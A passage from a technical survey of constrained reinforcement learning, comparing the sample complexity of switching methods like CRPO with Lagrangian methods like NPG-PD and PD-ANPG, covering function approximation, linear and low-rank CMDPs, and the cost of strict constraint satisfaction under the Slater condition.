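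For a general policy with parameters θ, the natural gradient direction is the vector w for which w·∇log π_θ(a|s) best predicts the advantage of each action, averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits. Ding and colleagues solve this regression with K rounds of stochastic gradient descent. Each round samples one state and action, estimates the advantage there from fresh runs, and moves w a little to reduce the prediction error. The algorithm runs one regression for the reward and one for the cost on the same runs, averages the iterates of w in each with more weight on the later ones, and combines the two directions using the current λ.

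Their theorem bounds the expected gap and violation by the sum of terms proportional to 1/√T and 1/√K, plus the error from using a limited policy class. Reaching accuracy ε, up to that error, therefore takes about 1/ε² updates with about 1/ε² rounds each, or 1/ε⁴ trajectories in total. With the other constants fixed, the bound on the gap requires about H¹⁰/ε² updates and H⁸/ε² rounds per update, where H is the horizon.

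The 1/√K term depends on *Fisher non-degeneracy*, the assumption that the response of the action probabilities to a parameter change, as measured by the Fisher information matrix, never falls below a fixed positive level in any direction of parameter space. Ding and colleagues note that Gaussian policies and some neural policies satisfy it but that softmax tables need not. A softmax table violates it because adding the same number to all the entries for one state leaves the policy unchanged, so the response in that direction is zero. Even without this redundancy, a two-action policy that takes one action with probability p has response p(1−p), which approaches 0 as p approaches 0 or 1.

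Without the assumption, the sampling error shrinks only as K^(−1/4), so each update needs about 1/ε⁴ rounds and the total rises to 1/ε⁶. The 2020 version of their work had the same total and also required the value estimates to be bounded, which the newer analysis does not.

For softmax tables, Ding and colleagues use a second algorithm that regresses action values on features. In a table, each state-action pair is its own feature, so the condition requires every pair to receive at least a fixed share of the visits. This resembles CRPO's assumption but is easier to meet, because the algorithm may choose the distribution of starting pairs. Starting runs from uniformly random pairs gives every pair a share of at least 1/(H·SA) under any policy. The total is again 1/ε⁴ trajectories.

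### Noise in a test and noise in a multiplier

Both published totals are 1/ε⁴, but for different reasons. NPG-PD uses only one run per update to measure the constraint and the rest to estimate the policy direction. A switching method cannot rely on so few runs to measure the constraint. The following argument is an inference from the two update rules, and none of the papers cited here spells it out.

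In the earlier problem with one risky and one safe action, a limit of 4 and a tolerance of 0.1, suppose that the policy steps use exact values but the switching method tests the constraint on the total cost of a single run that stops at random. Reward steps and cost steps change the log-odds by equal amounts, so the policy drifts until half of the runs pass the test. Many runs are short and low-cost, while a few are long and high-cost. A run has an even chance of costing 4 or less when the risky action has a probability of about 0.64, but the true cost value is then 6.4. The returned policy therefore exceeds the limit by about 2.4. Smaller steps do not help, because they only make the policy settle closer to that same probability.

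A multiplier learned from the same single runs avoids this problem. After each run, the update adds β × (measured cost − 4) to the multiplier. If the multiplier stays bounded, the measured costs cannot keep exceeding 4 on average, and neither can the true costs, because the measurement errors have mean zero. Over 10,000 updates, these errors average out to less than 0.1.

In the proof, the noise z_t in the measured cost is multiplied by λ_t, which depends only on earlier runs, so the product λ_t z_t has mean zero. The only lasting effect of the noise is to make the term βH²/2 somewhat larger, and this term shrinks with the multiplier's step size. A test breaks this independence because a policy passes more often when its measured cost happens to be too low. The errors among the passing policies therefore no longer average to zero.

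Averaging N runs per test reduces the noise. In the heating problem earlier, CRPO took 0.6 cost steps per reward step, which equals the best multiplier λ⋆. With a noisy test and small steps, the policy likewise settles where the odds of failing the test equal λ⋆. Let σ be the standard deviation of the measured cost of one run. The average of N runs then has standard deviation σ/√N and is roughly normal for large N. If λ⋆ = 10, ten tests in eleven must fail, which puts the true cost about 1.3σ/√N above the threshold. If λ⋆ = 0.6, the cost settles about 0.3σ/√N below the threshold, and the policy gives up some reward. In either case, keeping the shift below ε takes on the order of σ²/ε² runs per test. So a test that starts afresh at every update does need on the order of 1/ε² runs, and this requirement is not just a weakness of the proof.

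A multiplier cancels random errors in the measured cost but not systematic ones. Suppose the measured cost is always 0.5 too low, for example because the runs stop too early. The switching method then accepts policies whose true cost is 0.5 above its threshold, and the multiplier settles when the true cost is 0.5 above the limit. Both methods act as if the limit were 4.5, and in the heating problem both would gain 0.3 of reward value from the error.

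Both methods tolerate more error in the policy direction, because an error shared by all actions in a state cancels in the policy step.

### How Lagrangian methods reached 1/ε²

A single run is enough for the multiplier, so the remaining samples go to estimating the policy direction. In *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, Mondal and Aggarwal (2024) reduced the number of rounds this takes per update from about 1/ε² to about log(1/ε). Their algorithm, PD-ANPG (primal-dual accelerated natural policy gradient), has the same structure as sample-based NPG-PD, including the inner regression and the randomly stopped runs.

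Their main change is in how the proof accounts for errors in the direction. Earlier analyses bounded the typical size of the error, which falls only as 1/√K. Mondal and Aggarwal separate the error into its bias, meaning the difference between the average estimate and the true direction, and the random scatter around that average. Write w_t for the estimated direction at update t and α for the policy step size. With the multiplier held at its current value in each term, the average shortfall in the penalised value is at most

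√ε_bias + G · average‖E[w_t] − w_t⋆‖ + (Bα/2) · average E‖w_t‖² + KL₀/(αT),

where E[w_t] is the expected estimate given the current policy and multiplier, and w_t⋆ is the true direction. G and B bound the slope and curvature of log π_θ, KL₀ is the initial distance from the best policy, and ε_bias is the error of the policy class. The scatter appears only in the third term, where the step size α multiplies it. Since α shrinks as 1/√T, the scatter need not become small. It only has to stay bounded.

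The bias falls exponentially in K. Each inner step is linear in the current estimate and uses an unbiased gradient, so the expected estimate follows the path of noiseless gradient descent. That path converges to the solution exponentially fast when the regression problem satisfies Fisher non-degeneracy.

The bias of a value estimate can be much smaller than its typical error, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the true value is 6, each sample has a standard deviation of 10, and the estimate starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way towards each new sample. After 50 samples, the expected estimate is 5.97, so the bias is 0.03, but a single estimate has a standard deviation of about 2.3. An analysis based on the typical error must therefore allow for an error of about 2.3, rather than the 0.03 that matters when only the bias is used.

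With K of order log(1/ε) and T of order H⁶/ε², the algorithm needs about H⁷/ε² transitions, up to logarithms, to bring the gap and the violation each down to ε plus the error of the policy class. This total matches the lower bound in its dependence on ε. Mondal and Aggarwal point out that the older accounting would have given their algorithm a bound of order 1/ε⁴.

The inner loop runs accelerated stochastic gradient descent, which uses momentum to carry information from earlier gradients into each step. It then averages the second half of the iterates. Acceleration may matter less than the algorithm's name suggests. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent and a constant step, the bias also shrinks exponentially, as in the one-dimensional example. Moreover, the rate that Mondal and Aggarwal prove for the bias depends on the conditioning of the regression in the same way as the rate of unaccelerated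 gradient descent.

The result assumes Fisher non-degeneracy, so it does not cover tabular softmax policies, the setting of CRPO's main theorem. Mondal and Aggarwal's comparison of methods lists NPG-PD at about 1/ε² samples for softmax policies, but Ding and colleagues report 1/ε² as the number of updates with exact gradients and 1/ε⁴ as the number of trajectories. The comparison also lists PMD-PD, the method of Liu, Zhou and colleagues that adds the latest violation to the Lagrange multiplier, at 1/ε³ for softmax policies. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) proves that an algorithm that learns the transition probabilities from a simulator can solve tabular problems with on the order of 1/ε² samples in total, even with several constraints.

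A similar rate holds when the objective is the long-run average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* (Xu, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) proves that the optimality gap and the constraint violation shrink as 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, for general parametrised policies. T counts steps of interaction with the environment, not policy updates, so reaching accuracy ε takes about 1/ε² steps.

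This rate requires the learner to know the *mixing time*, roughly the number of steps before the starting state's influence fades. Otherwise, the rate becomes T^(−0.5+x) for a small x > 0 that the user chooses, and it holds only once T exceeds about the mixing time to the power 2/x. With x = 0.1 and a mixing time of 10 steps, the guarantee begins after about 10²⁰ steps, so in practice the user needs at least a rough estimate of the mixing time.

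### Can switching catch up?

The argument about bias and scatter applies to CRPO's policy steps too. The scatter in the value tables averages out over many small steps if the runs used for the test are separate from those used for the direction. Then only the test needs high accuracy, and it estimates one number per cost instead of a table with SA entries. This suggests that CRPO's published K is far too large for the direction, but that its dependence on ε is about right for the test.

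Suppose a simulator can start a run from any state and action, and continues each discounted run until the remaining steps have a negligible effect. One run from each state-action pair, or SA runs in all, then gives an unbiased table for both the reward and the cost. For softmax tables with S = 20, A = 5, H = 100 and ε = 10, the simplified proof for switching gives about 5 million updates. Each update uses 100 runs for the direction and about 26,000 for the test, enough to keep every test within 2 of the truth with 99% probability overall. The total is roughly 130 billion runs.

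The Lagrangian method needs only 101 runs per update but many more updates. With noisy values, the large policy step from the analysis with exact values no longer works, and the noise in the penalised values can be 1 + C times that in the reward, where C = 2H/ξ is the cap on the multiplier. The same type of proof gives

T = (1 + C)² H⁴ log A / (2ε²).

For a margin of ξ = 10, the Lagrangian method needs about 350 million updates and 36 billion runs, a quarter of the runs that switching needs. Halving ε multiplies the switching total by about 16 and the Lagrangian total by 4. Reducing the margin to 1 raises the Lagrangian total to over 3 trillion runs and leaves the switching total unchanged. So by this crude measure, the Lagrangian method's 1/ε² rate beats switching's 1/ε⁴ only when ε is small enough relative to the margin.

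Because consecutive policies are similar, the test can reuse runs from earlier updates. This can lower the total number of samples by a constant factor or by a power of H, but the total still grows as 1/ε⁴. With the step size from the simplified proof, one update can change a cost value by as much as ε/2 in the worst case. In most problems, the change is much smaller, and runs from dozens of earlier policies may still be useful. But the change per update and the accuracy that the test needs both shrink in proportion to ε, so the number of usable past policies does not grow as ε falls. Taking smaller steps doesn't help, because it increases the number of updates by the same factor.

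A more ambitious scheme would estimate only the change in cost from one policy to the next, by reweighting runs according to how much more or less likely the new policy makes them. The change is of order ε, and so is the noise in its estimate. About 1/ε runs per update might then suffice, with a full measurement of 1/ε² runs once every 1/ε updates, for a total of about 1/ε³. This argument is only a sketch, without a proof. Ding and colleagues list reusing samples from earlier policies as an open problem for their own method.

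Averaging over the whole history would remove the noise, but it would also make the method effectively primal-dual. If the method chooses between reward and cost steps using the running total of all measured excess costs, that total acts as a multiplier.

The best proved total for a switching method in Mondal and Aggarwal's comparison is CRPO's 1/ε⁴. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (Satheesh, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) surveys later methods without a multiplier, all for the harder problem with uncertain transition probabilities. The best of these also need 1/ε⁴, including the paper's own algorithm, which at each update reduces the larger of the scaled objective and the worst violation. There may be no better result because most work on sample efficiency has gone into methods with a multiplier. No lower bound rules out a switching method with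 a total of 1/ε².

The table leaves out constants and logarithms, and "class error" stands for the error due to a limited policy class.

| Method | Setting | Access to data | Main assumptions | Total samples for accuracy ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPO, Xu and colleagues | Discounted, softmax table | Independent transitions from each policy's long-run distribution | Every policy keeps visiting every state and action | SA·H⁹/ε⁴ transitions (recomputed) |
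| Sample-based NPG-PD, Ding and colleagues | Discounted, general smooth policies | Runs that stop at random and can restart from a sampled state | Slater condition, Fisher non-degeneracy | 1/ε⁴ trajectories, plus class error |
| Sample-based NPG-PD for linear features, Ding and colleagues | Discounted, includes softmax tables | Same, with a choice of starting pairs | Slater condition; for tables, a minimum share of visits to every pair | 1/ε⁴ trajectories, plus class error |
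| PD-ANPG, Mondal and Aggarwal | Discounted, general smooth policies | Runs that stop at random and can restart from a sampled state | Slater condition, Fisher non-degeneracy | H⁷/ε² transitions, plus class error |
| Primal-dual actor-critic, Xu, Ganesh and colleagues | Average reward, general policies | Interaction over T steps | Known mixing time | 1/ε² transitions |
| Primal-only actor-critic, Satheesh and colleagues | Average cost, uncertain transition probabilities | Samples from one nominal model | Every policy can reach every state; slackness in the constraints | 1/ε⁴, or 1/ε⁶ without slackness |

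## When the state space is too large for a table

A thermostat that reads humidity, sunshine and the hour as well as two temperatures has far more states than any controller can visit. A table with one entry per state and action is then useless, because most entries never receive any data. *Function approximation* replaces the table with a formula that has far fewer parameters, such as a neural network or a weighted sum of features, so that experience in one state also informs the estimates for similar states. Xu and colleagues and Ding and colleagues both extend their guarantees to this setting. Their bounds on the gap and the violation then take the form

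(constant)/√T + (floor),

where the floor does not shrink as the number of updates T grows.

The error floor arises because the proofs derive the final bound by averaging one inequality per update over all T updates. An error in the estimated action values adds a term to that update's inequality. Random errors may average out over many updates, but if no setting of the parameters fits the true values, similar errors recur at every update and their average is as large as a single one. More iterations cannot remove these errors, though a wider network or better features can.

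### CRPO with a neural network

Xu and colleagues use a network with one hidden layer of w units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the features of a state and action, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network multiplies the units' outputs by fixed random coefficients, adds them up and divides by √w. The policy is a softmax of such a network. Each critic has the same shape and starts from the same random weights, which lets a policy update add the critic's weights, times a step size, to the policy's weights. The constraint test averages the critic's output over about T log T state-action pairs and, as with tables, needs no new data.

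The theorem rests on four stated assumptions:

1. Under every policy's long-run distribution, the feature vectors do not pile up near any plane through the origin. A unit switches on or off at such a plane, so this keeps the network close to a linear function of its weights.
2. For every policy, an infinitely wide network of this kind, with weights near their starting values, can represent the true action values of the reward and of every cost.
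3. Single critic updates rarely stray far from their average.
4. The critic outputs that enter the constraint test rarely stray far from theirs.

The third and fourth assumptions only improve the dependence on the failure probability. The first assumption fails whenever there are finitely many states and actions, because the features then take finitely many values and a plane through any value that occurs has positive probability. This theorem therefore does not include the tabular one as a special case.

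The appendix adds a fifth assumption, which Xu and colleagues describe as involving no loss of generality. It requires a constant C such that, for every policy π in the class with long-run distribution μ_π,

Σ_{s,a} ν_{π⋆}(s,a)² / μ_π(s,a) ≤ C²

(an integral if the states are continuous). This means every policy must keep visiting the state-action pairs that the best feasible policy π⋆ visits. In a one-state problem where π⋆ always takes an action that the current policy takes with probability 0.0001, C is at least 100. The condition is restrictive because the floor grows in proportion to C.

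Under these assumptions, the main text bounds both the gap and the violation, up to constants and logarithms, by

H/√T + H^2.5/w^(1/8).

The exponent ⅛ reflects how close the network is to linear. Training may move the weight vector by at most a fixed distance, so a typical unit in a network of width w moves by about 1/√w, and only about a 1/√w fraction of the units switch on or off for a given input. This causes an error of about w^(−1/4) in the critic's update direction. The proof bounds the critic's squared error by this quantity, so the error itself is about w^(−1/8). After √w/H² critic steps, the network's width limits the accuracy and further steps help little.

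Halving the floor requires a network 256 times as wide. With H = 100 and w = 128, the floor is about 54,000 before constants, while values reach only 100. The bound is therefore vacuous for networks of the size Xu and colleagues used in their experiments. Those networks also had a second hidden layer, which the theorem does not cover.

### What accuracy ε costs

To lower the error floor to ε, the width w must be about H²⁰/ε⁸. The critic then needs √w/H² = H⁸/ε⁴ steps per update. If the other error term is H/√T, as in the main text, H²/ε² updates suffice, for a total of H¹⁰/ε⁶ transitions.

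That total is too low, because the main text is inconsistent about the width. It sets the tolerance to about wH/√T plus the floor, yet bounds the violation by H/√T plus the floor. CRPO accepts any policy within the tolerance, so the proof cannot guarantee a smaller violation than that. The restated theorem in the appendix has the factor w in both bounds. For a network of fixed width this is only a constant, but it matters when the width has to grow as ε falls. (The restatement also has a stray factor of about √T in the floor of the tolerance and of the violation bound. The derivation does not produce it.)

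The factor w arises for the same kind of reason as the √(SA) in the tabular bound, because the proof measures an update by the length of the parameter change. Each of the w units starts with weights of a fixed size, so the critic's weight vector is about √w long, however small the network's outputs are. A smaller policy step, proportional to 1/√(wT) instead of 1/√T, would reduce the factor from w to √w. Xu and colleagues do not make this change, but their inequalities allow it.

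| Version of the bound | Updates | Critic steps per update | Total transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | H²/ε² | H⁸/ε⁴ | H¹⁰/ε⁶ |
| Appendix, with the factor w | H⁴²/ε¹⁸ | H⁸/ε⁴ | H⁵⁰/ε²² |
| Same proof, smaller policy step | H²²/ε¹⁰ | H⁸/ε⁴ | H³⁰/ε¹⁴ |

For H = 100 and ε = 10, the totals are 10¹⁴, 10⁷⁸ and 10⁴⁶. They don't predict how many samples a real run needs, but they show that this theorem gives no useful sample bound for a network whose width is chosen to reach a given accuracy.

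### Three measures of misfit for NPG-PD

Ding and colleagues first study *log-linear* policies, which apply a softmax to a weighted sum of D given features φ(s,a). (The number of features is usually written d, but here d is the cost limit.) At each update, the algorithm runs the two regressions described earlier, one for the reward and one for the cost, now regressing action values on the features. Three quantities describe how good the fits are.

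The *estimation error* ε_est is how much the squared error of the computed fit exceeds that of the best possible fit, measured on the states and actions in the training data. It comes from having limited data, and with K samples it is typically about 1/√K.

The *transfer error* ε_trans is the squared error of the best possible fit, measured in the states that π⋆ visits, with actions drawn uniformly. Suppose the only feature for high heat is x, the number of degrees below 20 °C, and the true action value is x²/10. If a policy keeps the house at x = 2, the true value is 0.4, which the fit 0.2x matches exactly. If the best feasible policy saves electricity by letting the house cool to x = 10, the true value is 10, but the fit predicts 2. Collecting more data at x = 2 would not reduce this error.

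The *relative condition number* κ compares π⋆ with the distribution ν₀ from which the algorithm starts its training runs:

κ = the largest value, over all vectors x, of E_{ν⋆}[(x·φ)²] / E_{ν₀}[(x·φ)²],

where ν⋆ is the distribution used for the transfer error. A large κ means that π⋆ relies on a combination of features that the training runs rarely exercise, so that a small error in the training data can hide a large one where it counts.

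κ can be far smaller than a ratio of probabilities. If ν₀ is uniform over 10,000 state-action pairs and π⋆ stays in one state with five actions, ν⋆ gives some pairs 2,000 times the probability that ν₀ does. But if 10 features describe all the pairs and ν₀ exercises each combination of them well, κ may be about 10. Ding and colleagues also give a version of the theorem that uses the more familiar error on the training distribution in place of the transfer error. That version has to multiply the error by the largest ratio of probabilities.

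### How the errors enter the bounds

For log-linear policies, the expected gap and violation are at most

gap: C₁H⁵/√T + (2 + 4/ξ) H² [ √(A ε_trans) + √(κ A H ε_est) ],

violation: C₂H⁴/√T + (4 + 2ξ) H [ √(A ε_trans) + √(κ A H ε_est) ].

C₁ and C₂ depend on the margin ξ, the number of actions A, and the limits on the size of the features and fitted coefficients. The extra H beside κ appears because only about one in every H steps comes directly from ν₀, and the rest come from wherever the policy goes next.

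A small margin ξ raises the error floor for the reward gap but not for the constraint violation. The policy step multiplies errors in the fitted cost values by λ, which can be as large as the cap 2H/ξ, so 1/ξ appears in the floor of the gap. To bound the violation, the proof divides by H/ξ, as in the tabular case, which cancels the 1/ξ in the floor. In the violation bound, 1/ξ remains only in C₂, which multiplies the part that shrinks as T grows.

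The theorem for general smooth policies, which include some neural networks, has the same form. The algorithm fits advantages with the gradient of log π_θ(a|s) instead of fixed features. This gradient changes during training, so the bound on κ has to hold on average over the policies the algorithm produces. The factor A disappears because ν⋆ draws actions from π⋆ instead of uniformly, and the remaining constants are half as large.

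### Working without duality in a small policy class

Strong duality can fail when policies are restricted to a limited class. Ding and colleagues cite a result showing that the gap between the optimal values of the constrained problem and its dual is then at most a problem-dependent constant times the policy approximation error, which is the largest difference in action probabilities between a policy and its approximation in the class.

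Their convergence proof does not need this result, because it compares the iterates with the best feasible policy among *all* policies. The limits of the class then matter only through errors in predicting the advantages of the actions that π⋆ takes, and these errors set the error floor. The policy that satisfies the Slater condition need not be in the class either.

The drawback is a demanding benchmark. Even if the features leave out the outdoor temperature, the theorem compares the result with the best policy that uses both thermometer readings. The floor may then be high even if the algorithm finds the best policy its features allow. The neural version of CRPO uses the same benchmark, but its second assumption rules out missing information of this kind.

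### Comparing the assumptions

CRPO's theorem assumes that the true action values of every policy lie in a specific class of functions. NPG-PD needs no such condition because its bound counts any misfit as part of the transfer error. CRPO's theorem gives the rate at which widening the network lowers the error floor, while the NPG-PD theorems leave the transfer error as an unknown constant, which is hard to measure because it depends on the states π⋆ visits. For a user with fixed hand-made features, only the NPG-PD theorem applies. For a user who can widen the network at will and trusts CRPO's assumption, only CRPO's floor is known to vanish.

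CRPO requires every policy in the class to keep visiting the states that π⋆ visits. NPG-PD requires only that the starting distribution of its training runs cover the feature combinations that π⋆ uses, and the user chooses that distribution. This condition is weaker for anyone with a simulator, but without one the advantage is mostly theoretical.

As with tables, the user must know a valid margin ξ to run NPG-PD but not to run CRPO. However, CRPO's tolerance must now be at least as large as the floor, which depends on the constant C and other unknown quantities. If the tolerance is too small, the proof no longer guarantees that any policy passes the test, and CRPO may have nothing to return. NPG-PD always returns a mixture, whatever its quality.

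**How much a misfit costs.** Suppose that every estimated action value is wrong by at most e, for either method. By the simplified proof for switching, the bound on the gap rises by about 2He and the bound on the violation by about 4He. For NPG-PD, the corresponding terms are 2He(1 + 2H/ξ) and 2e(ξ + 2H). With H = 100 and ξ = 10:

| Method | Increase in the gap bound | Increase in the violation bound |
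|---|---|---|
| Switching | 200e | 400e |
| NPG-PD | 4,200e | 420e |

The two methods' bounds on constraint violation are about equally sensitive to e, but the bound on the reward gap is about twenty times more sensitive with a multiplier. This is a worst case, in which λ stays at its cap. If λ settles near 0.6, as in the heating problem, the gap bound increases by about 320e. The comparison therefore favours switching mainly when the best multiplier is large.

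### Known features: linear CMDPs

In one class of large problems the transfer error vanishes. A CMDP is *linear* if D known features determine the transition probabilities, the rewards and the costs through weighted sums:

P(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)·μ(s′), r(s,a) = φ(s,a)·ψ_r, c(s,a) = φ(s,a)·ψ_c,

where the μ(s′), ψ_r and ψ_c are vectors of D coefficients. The action value of any policy π is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, so

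Q_r^π(s,a) = φ(s,a)·[ ψ_r + γ Σ_{s′} μ(s′) V_r^π(s′) ].

The bracketed term does not depend on s or a, so every policy's action values are exactly a weighted sum of the features. A table is the special case with one feature per state-action pair, so D = SA.

*Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) uses this structure in a Lagrangian algorithm with a simulator. The algorithm first chooses a *coreset* of about D state-action pairs whose features together span the feature space well. It draws many next states for each pair and stores them, so it needs no new data later. For each value of the multiplier, it uses regression on the stored data to solve an unconstrained problem whose reward combines the original reward with the cost weighted by the multiplier. It then estimates the cost of the resulting policy, adjusts the multiplier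 and repeats.

The algorithm needs a separate regression to estimate the cost because, with linear features, it otherwise obtains an accurate value only for the reward minus λ times the cost. Errors in the two parts can cancel. For example, at λ = 2, a reward value that is too high by 2 and a cost value that is too high by 1 still give the correct combined value. With a table, the algorithm can estimate the transition probabilities themselves, and accurate probabilities give accurate values for both the reward and the cost. An earlier algorithm for learning without a simulator handled the problem by requiring accurate estimates of all possible value functions at once, which multiplies the number of samples by another factor of D.

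For relaxed feasibility, the total is

D²H⁴/ε²

queries up to logarithms, for ε up to 1. One factor D counts the pairs in the coreset, and the other covers the loss of accuracy when the regression extrapolates from them to the remaining pairs. The number of states does not appear. A lower bound of D²H³/ε² holds even without a constraint, so the dependence on D and ε is the best possible and at most one factor of H is superfluous. A known method removes that factor for unconstrained problems by choosing the coreset according to how much the next state's value varies. With a multiplier, the priced reward changes at every iteration, so the algorithm would need a new coreset and new data each time. Strict feasibility multiplies the bound by H²/ξ².

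The near-optimal sample count for tables is SA·H³/ε², so the linear bound is smaller only if SA exceeds D²H. With 10 features and H = 100, the two are equal at 10,000 state-action pairs, for instance 2,000 states with five heater settings. With a finer grid, the linear method needs less data, provided that the 10 features determine the transitions. Liu, Yang and Vaswani assume that the features fit exactly. An approximate fit would again leave an error that more samples could not remove.

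If NPG-PD started its training runs from the coreset with suitable weights, κ would be at most 2D, however many states there are.

### Learned features: low-rank CMDPs

Usually the learner isn't given the right features. In a *low-rank* CMDP the transition probabilities still have the form φ(s,a)·μ(s′), but both φ and μ are unknown. Zhou and colleagues assume that the true pair belongs to a finite list of candidates. The number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so a million candidates contribute a factor of about 14.

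In each round, the algorithm samples a state that the previous policy visits and then takes three consecutive steps with partly random actions. It selects the candidate model that makes all the transitions so far most likely, and adds a bonus to the reward and the utility wherever the learned features have had little data. It then computes the best policy for the current multiplier in the learned model and adjusts the multiplier. The first two sampled steps determine the size of the bonus, and the third provides the data to control errors passed on from the second.

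When the sampling steps choose actions uniformly at random, the regret of the returned policies over K rounds is at most of order A·b·D²H²√K/θ, and their soft violation is at most A·b·D²H²√K. Zhou and colleagues scale rewards so that a policy's total value lies between 0 and 1. Here θ is the Slater margin on that scale, and b is the cap on the bonus. Their summary tables omit b, which is at least about √D under their parameter choices.

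On the scale used elsewhere in this comparison, θ is ξ/H, and an accuracy of ε becomes ε/H. Taking b = √D, the average gap and violation of the returned policies fall to ε after about

gap: A²D⁵H⁸/(ξ²ε²) rounds, violation: A²D⁵H⁶/ε² rounds.

The 1/ε² factor matches the simulator result, but the other factors are much larger, and a round that starts from a reset takes about H steps. With A = 5, D = 10, H = 100, ξ = 10 and ε = 1, the gap bound is about 10²² transitions, compared with 10¹⁰ queries for the linear problem with a simulator. Part of the difference comes from the extra samples the learner needs to find the features. The number of actions now matters because the learner has to try them all at random. Another part is probably slack in the analysis, but it is hard to tell how much without a matching lower bound.

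The result is less practical than its rate suggests because it assumes the algorithm can find the most likely candidate exactly and plan exactly in the learned model. The theorem also does not cover the case where the true model is missing from the list. Zhou and colleagues state that the guarantee would apply to a different way of learning features only if it met the same accuracy condition on all three sampling steps.

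### Would switching work here?

The linear and low-rank results both use a multiplier, but linear structure does not require one. A switching method such as CRPO needs separate action values for the reward and each cost, and the least-squares evaluation of Liu, Yang and Vaswani can estimate these one at a time. CRPO could use it to evaluate every new policy from the stored simulator data, without further queries.

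An error of e in the action values adds about 4He to the violation bound, so e has to be of order ε/H. If the evaluation reaches accuracy e for every action value with D²H⁴/e² queries, the total would be roughly D²H⁶/ε². A proof would also have to account for each policy's dependence on the data used to evaluate it, which might add a factor of D.

This would be worse than the Lagrangian bound by a factor of H², but it would not need a Slater margin. It would also avoid the 1/ε⁴ dependence of sample-based CRPO, because each constraint test would use stored data instead of fresh runs.

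## The Slater condition and the price of zero violation

If the user accepts a violation of up to ε, neither family needs a Slater margin. If the returned policy must not exceed the limit at all, both need one, and the number of samples grows as the margin ξ shrinks. With a simulator, the minimum number of samples for the hardest problems is known up to constants and logarithmic factors, and ruling out violations multiplies it by about H²/ξ².

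### Making a margin by loosening the limit

A Lagrangian proof needs the Slater condition to bound the multiplier, because λ⋆ ≤ H/ξ gives no finite bound when the Slater margin ξ is 0. The switching proof does not use the condition.

A user who tolerates a violation of ε can create the missing margin by training with the limit d + ε/2. Every policy that meets the original limit then has at least ε/2 to spare, so the optimal multiplier for the looser problem is at most 2H/ε. The optimal reward under the looser limit is at least V_r(π⋆), so the change loses no reward. If the learned policy exceeds the looser limit by at most ε/2, its cost value is at most d + ε.

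In the heating problem, a limit of 0 leaves no margin. Raising it to 0.25 creates a margin of 0.25, which bounds the best multiplier by 10/0.25 = 40. (Its actual value is 0.6.)

Vaswani and colleagues loosen the limit by 3ε/8. Their algorithm works in an estimated model of the transitions, where estimation error can make π⋆ appear to exceed the limit. The looser limit also keeps π⋆ feasible in that model. The permitted violation of ε is then made up of 3ε/8 for the looser limit, ε/4 for stopping the optimisation early and 3ε/8 for estimation error.

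Without a known margin, the cap on the multiplier is larger, so the algorithm needs more iterations. Their cap is 6.4H/ε, and the number of iterations grows as H⁴/ε⁴, whereas a cap based on a known margin ξ would give H⁴/(ξ²ε²). With H = 100 and ε = 10, the cap is 64 and their theorem requires about 26 million iterations. A cap of 20, which a known margin of 10 would justify, needs about a tenth as many. The extra iterations add computing time but no samples, because all iterations use the same stored data.

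NPG-PD draws new data for every update, so the extra iterations require more samples. With exact values and a well-chosen multiplier step, the earlier count was 4H⁴/(ξε²) updates. Replacing both ξ and ε by ε/2 gives 32H⁴/ε³, or 3.2 million in the example, against 800,000 for switching with five actions. With simulated runs, the same replacement raises the Lagrangian total from 36 billion runs to about 550 billion. The total then grows as 1/ε⁴, the same rate as switching, instead of 1/ε². The sampling advantage of a multiplier therefore depends on having a real margin, at least for methods that collect fresh data at each update.

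### What a tighter limit costs in reward

An algorithm can rule out violations by training with a limit of d − δ and keeping its errors below δ. The tighter limit lowers the best achievable reward, and the Slater condition bounds this reduction.

Let π̄ be a policy with V_c(π̄) ≤ d − ξ. At the start of each run, choose π̄ with probability δ/ξ and π⋆ otherwise. This mixture has a cost value of at most

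(1 − δ/ξ) d + (δ/ξ)(d − ξ) = d − δ,

so it meets the tighter limit. Its reward value is lower than that of π⋆ by

(δ/ξ)(V_r(π⋆) − V_r(π̄)) ≤ δH/ξ.

The best policy under the tighter limit does at least as well as this mixture, so tightening by δ loses at most δH/ξ. The touching line from the duality argument also shows that the loss is at least λ⋆δ.

In the heating problem, lowering the limit from 4 to 3.5 reduces the best reward value from 6.4 to 6.1. Always choosing low heat has a margin of 4 and a reward value 2.4 below the optimum, so the formula with the actual reward difference gives 0.5 × 2.4/4 = 0.3, exactly the loss in reward value. The cruder bound δH/ξ gives 1.25.

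Now set

δ = εξ/(2H).

Tightening then loses at most ε/2 of reward, which leaves ε/2 for the algorithm's optimality gap. The algorithm also has to keep its violation of the tighter limit below δ, which is 2H/ξ times smaller than ε. If it needs ε^(−k) samples for accuracy ε, it needs about (2H/ξ)^k times as many for accuracy δ. For H = 10 and ξ = 4, this factor is 25 when k = 2 and 625 when k = 4. For H = 100 and ξ = 10, it is 400 when k = 2 and 160,000 when k = 4.

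The published sample bounds for CRPO and sample-based NPG-PD have k = 4, while newer Lagrangian methods such as PD-ANPG have k = 2. A strict limit therefore raises the sample bound far more for a method with a poor rate in ε.

### Tightening a switching method

For CRPO, tightening the limit only changes the threshold in the constraint test. If the limit is d − τ and the tolerance is τ, the algorithm takes a reward step whenever the cost value is at most d. If the cost values are exact, every policy that passes the test meets the original limit, so the returned policy does too.

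The user doesn't need to know ξ to run this version. The proof holds for any comparison policy that meets the tighter limit, so CRPO comes within τ of the best policy with a cost value of at most d − τ. ξ only affects how much lower that policy's reward is than the optimum under the original limit. If no policy has a cost as low as d − τ, the proof no longer guarantees that any policy passes, and CRPO may have nothing to return.

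With τ = εξ/(2H), the simplified proof requires 2H⁶ log A/(ξ²ε²) updates. With simulated runs, each test must also distinguish cost values that differ by about δ. For H = 100, ε = 10 and ξ = 10, δ is 0.5, so each test needs 400 times as many runs as before. There are also 400 times as many updates, which gives the factor of 160,000.

### Tightening NPG-PD

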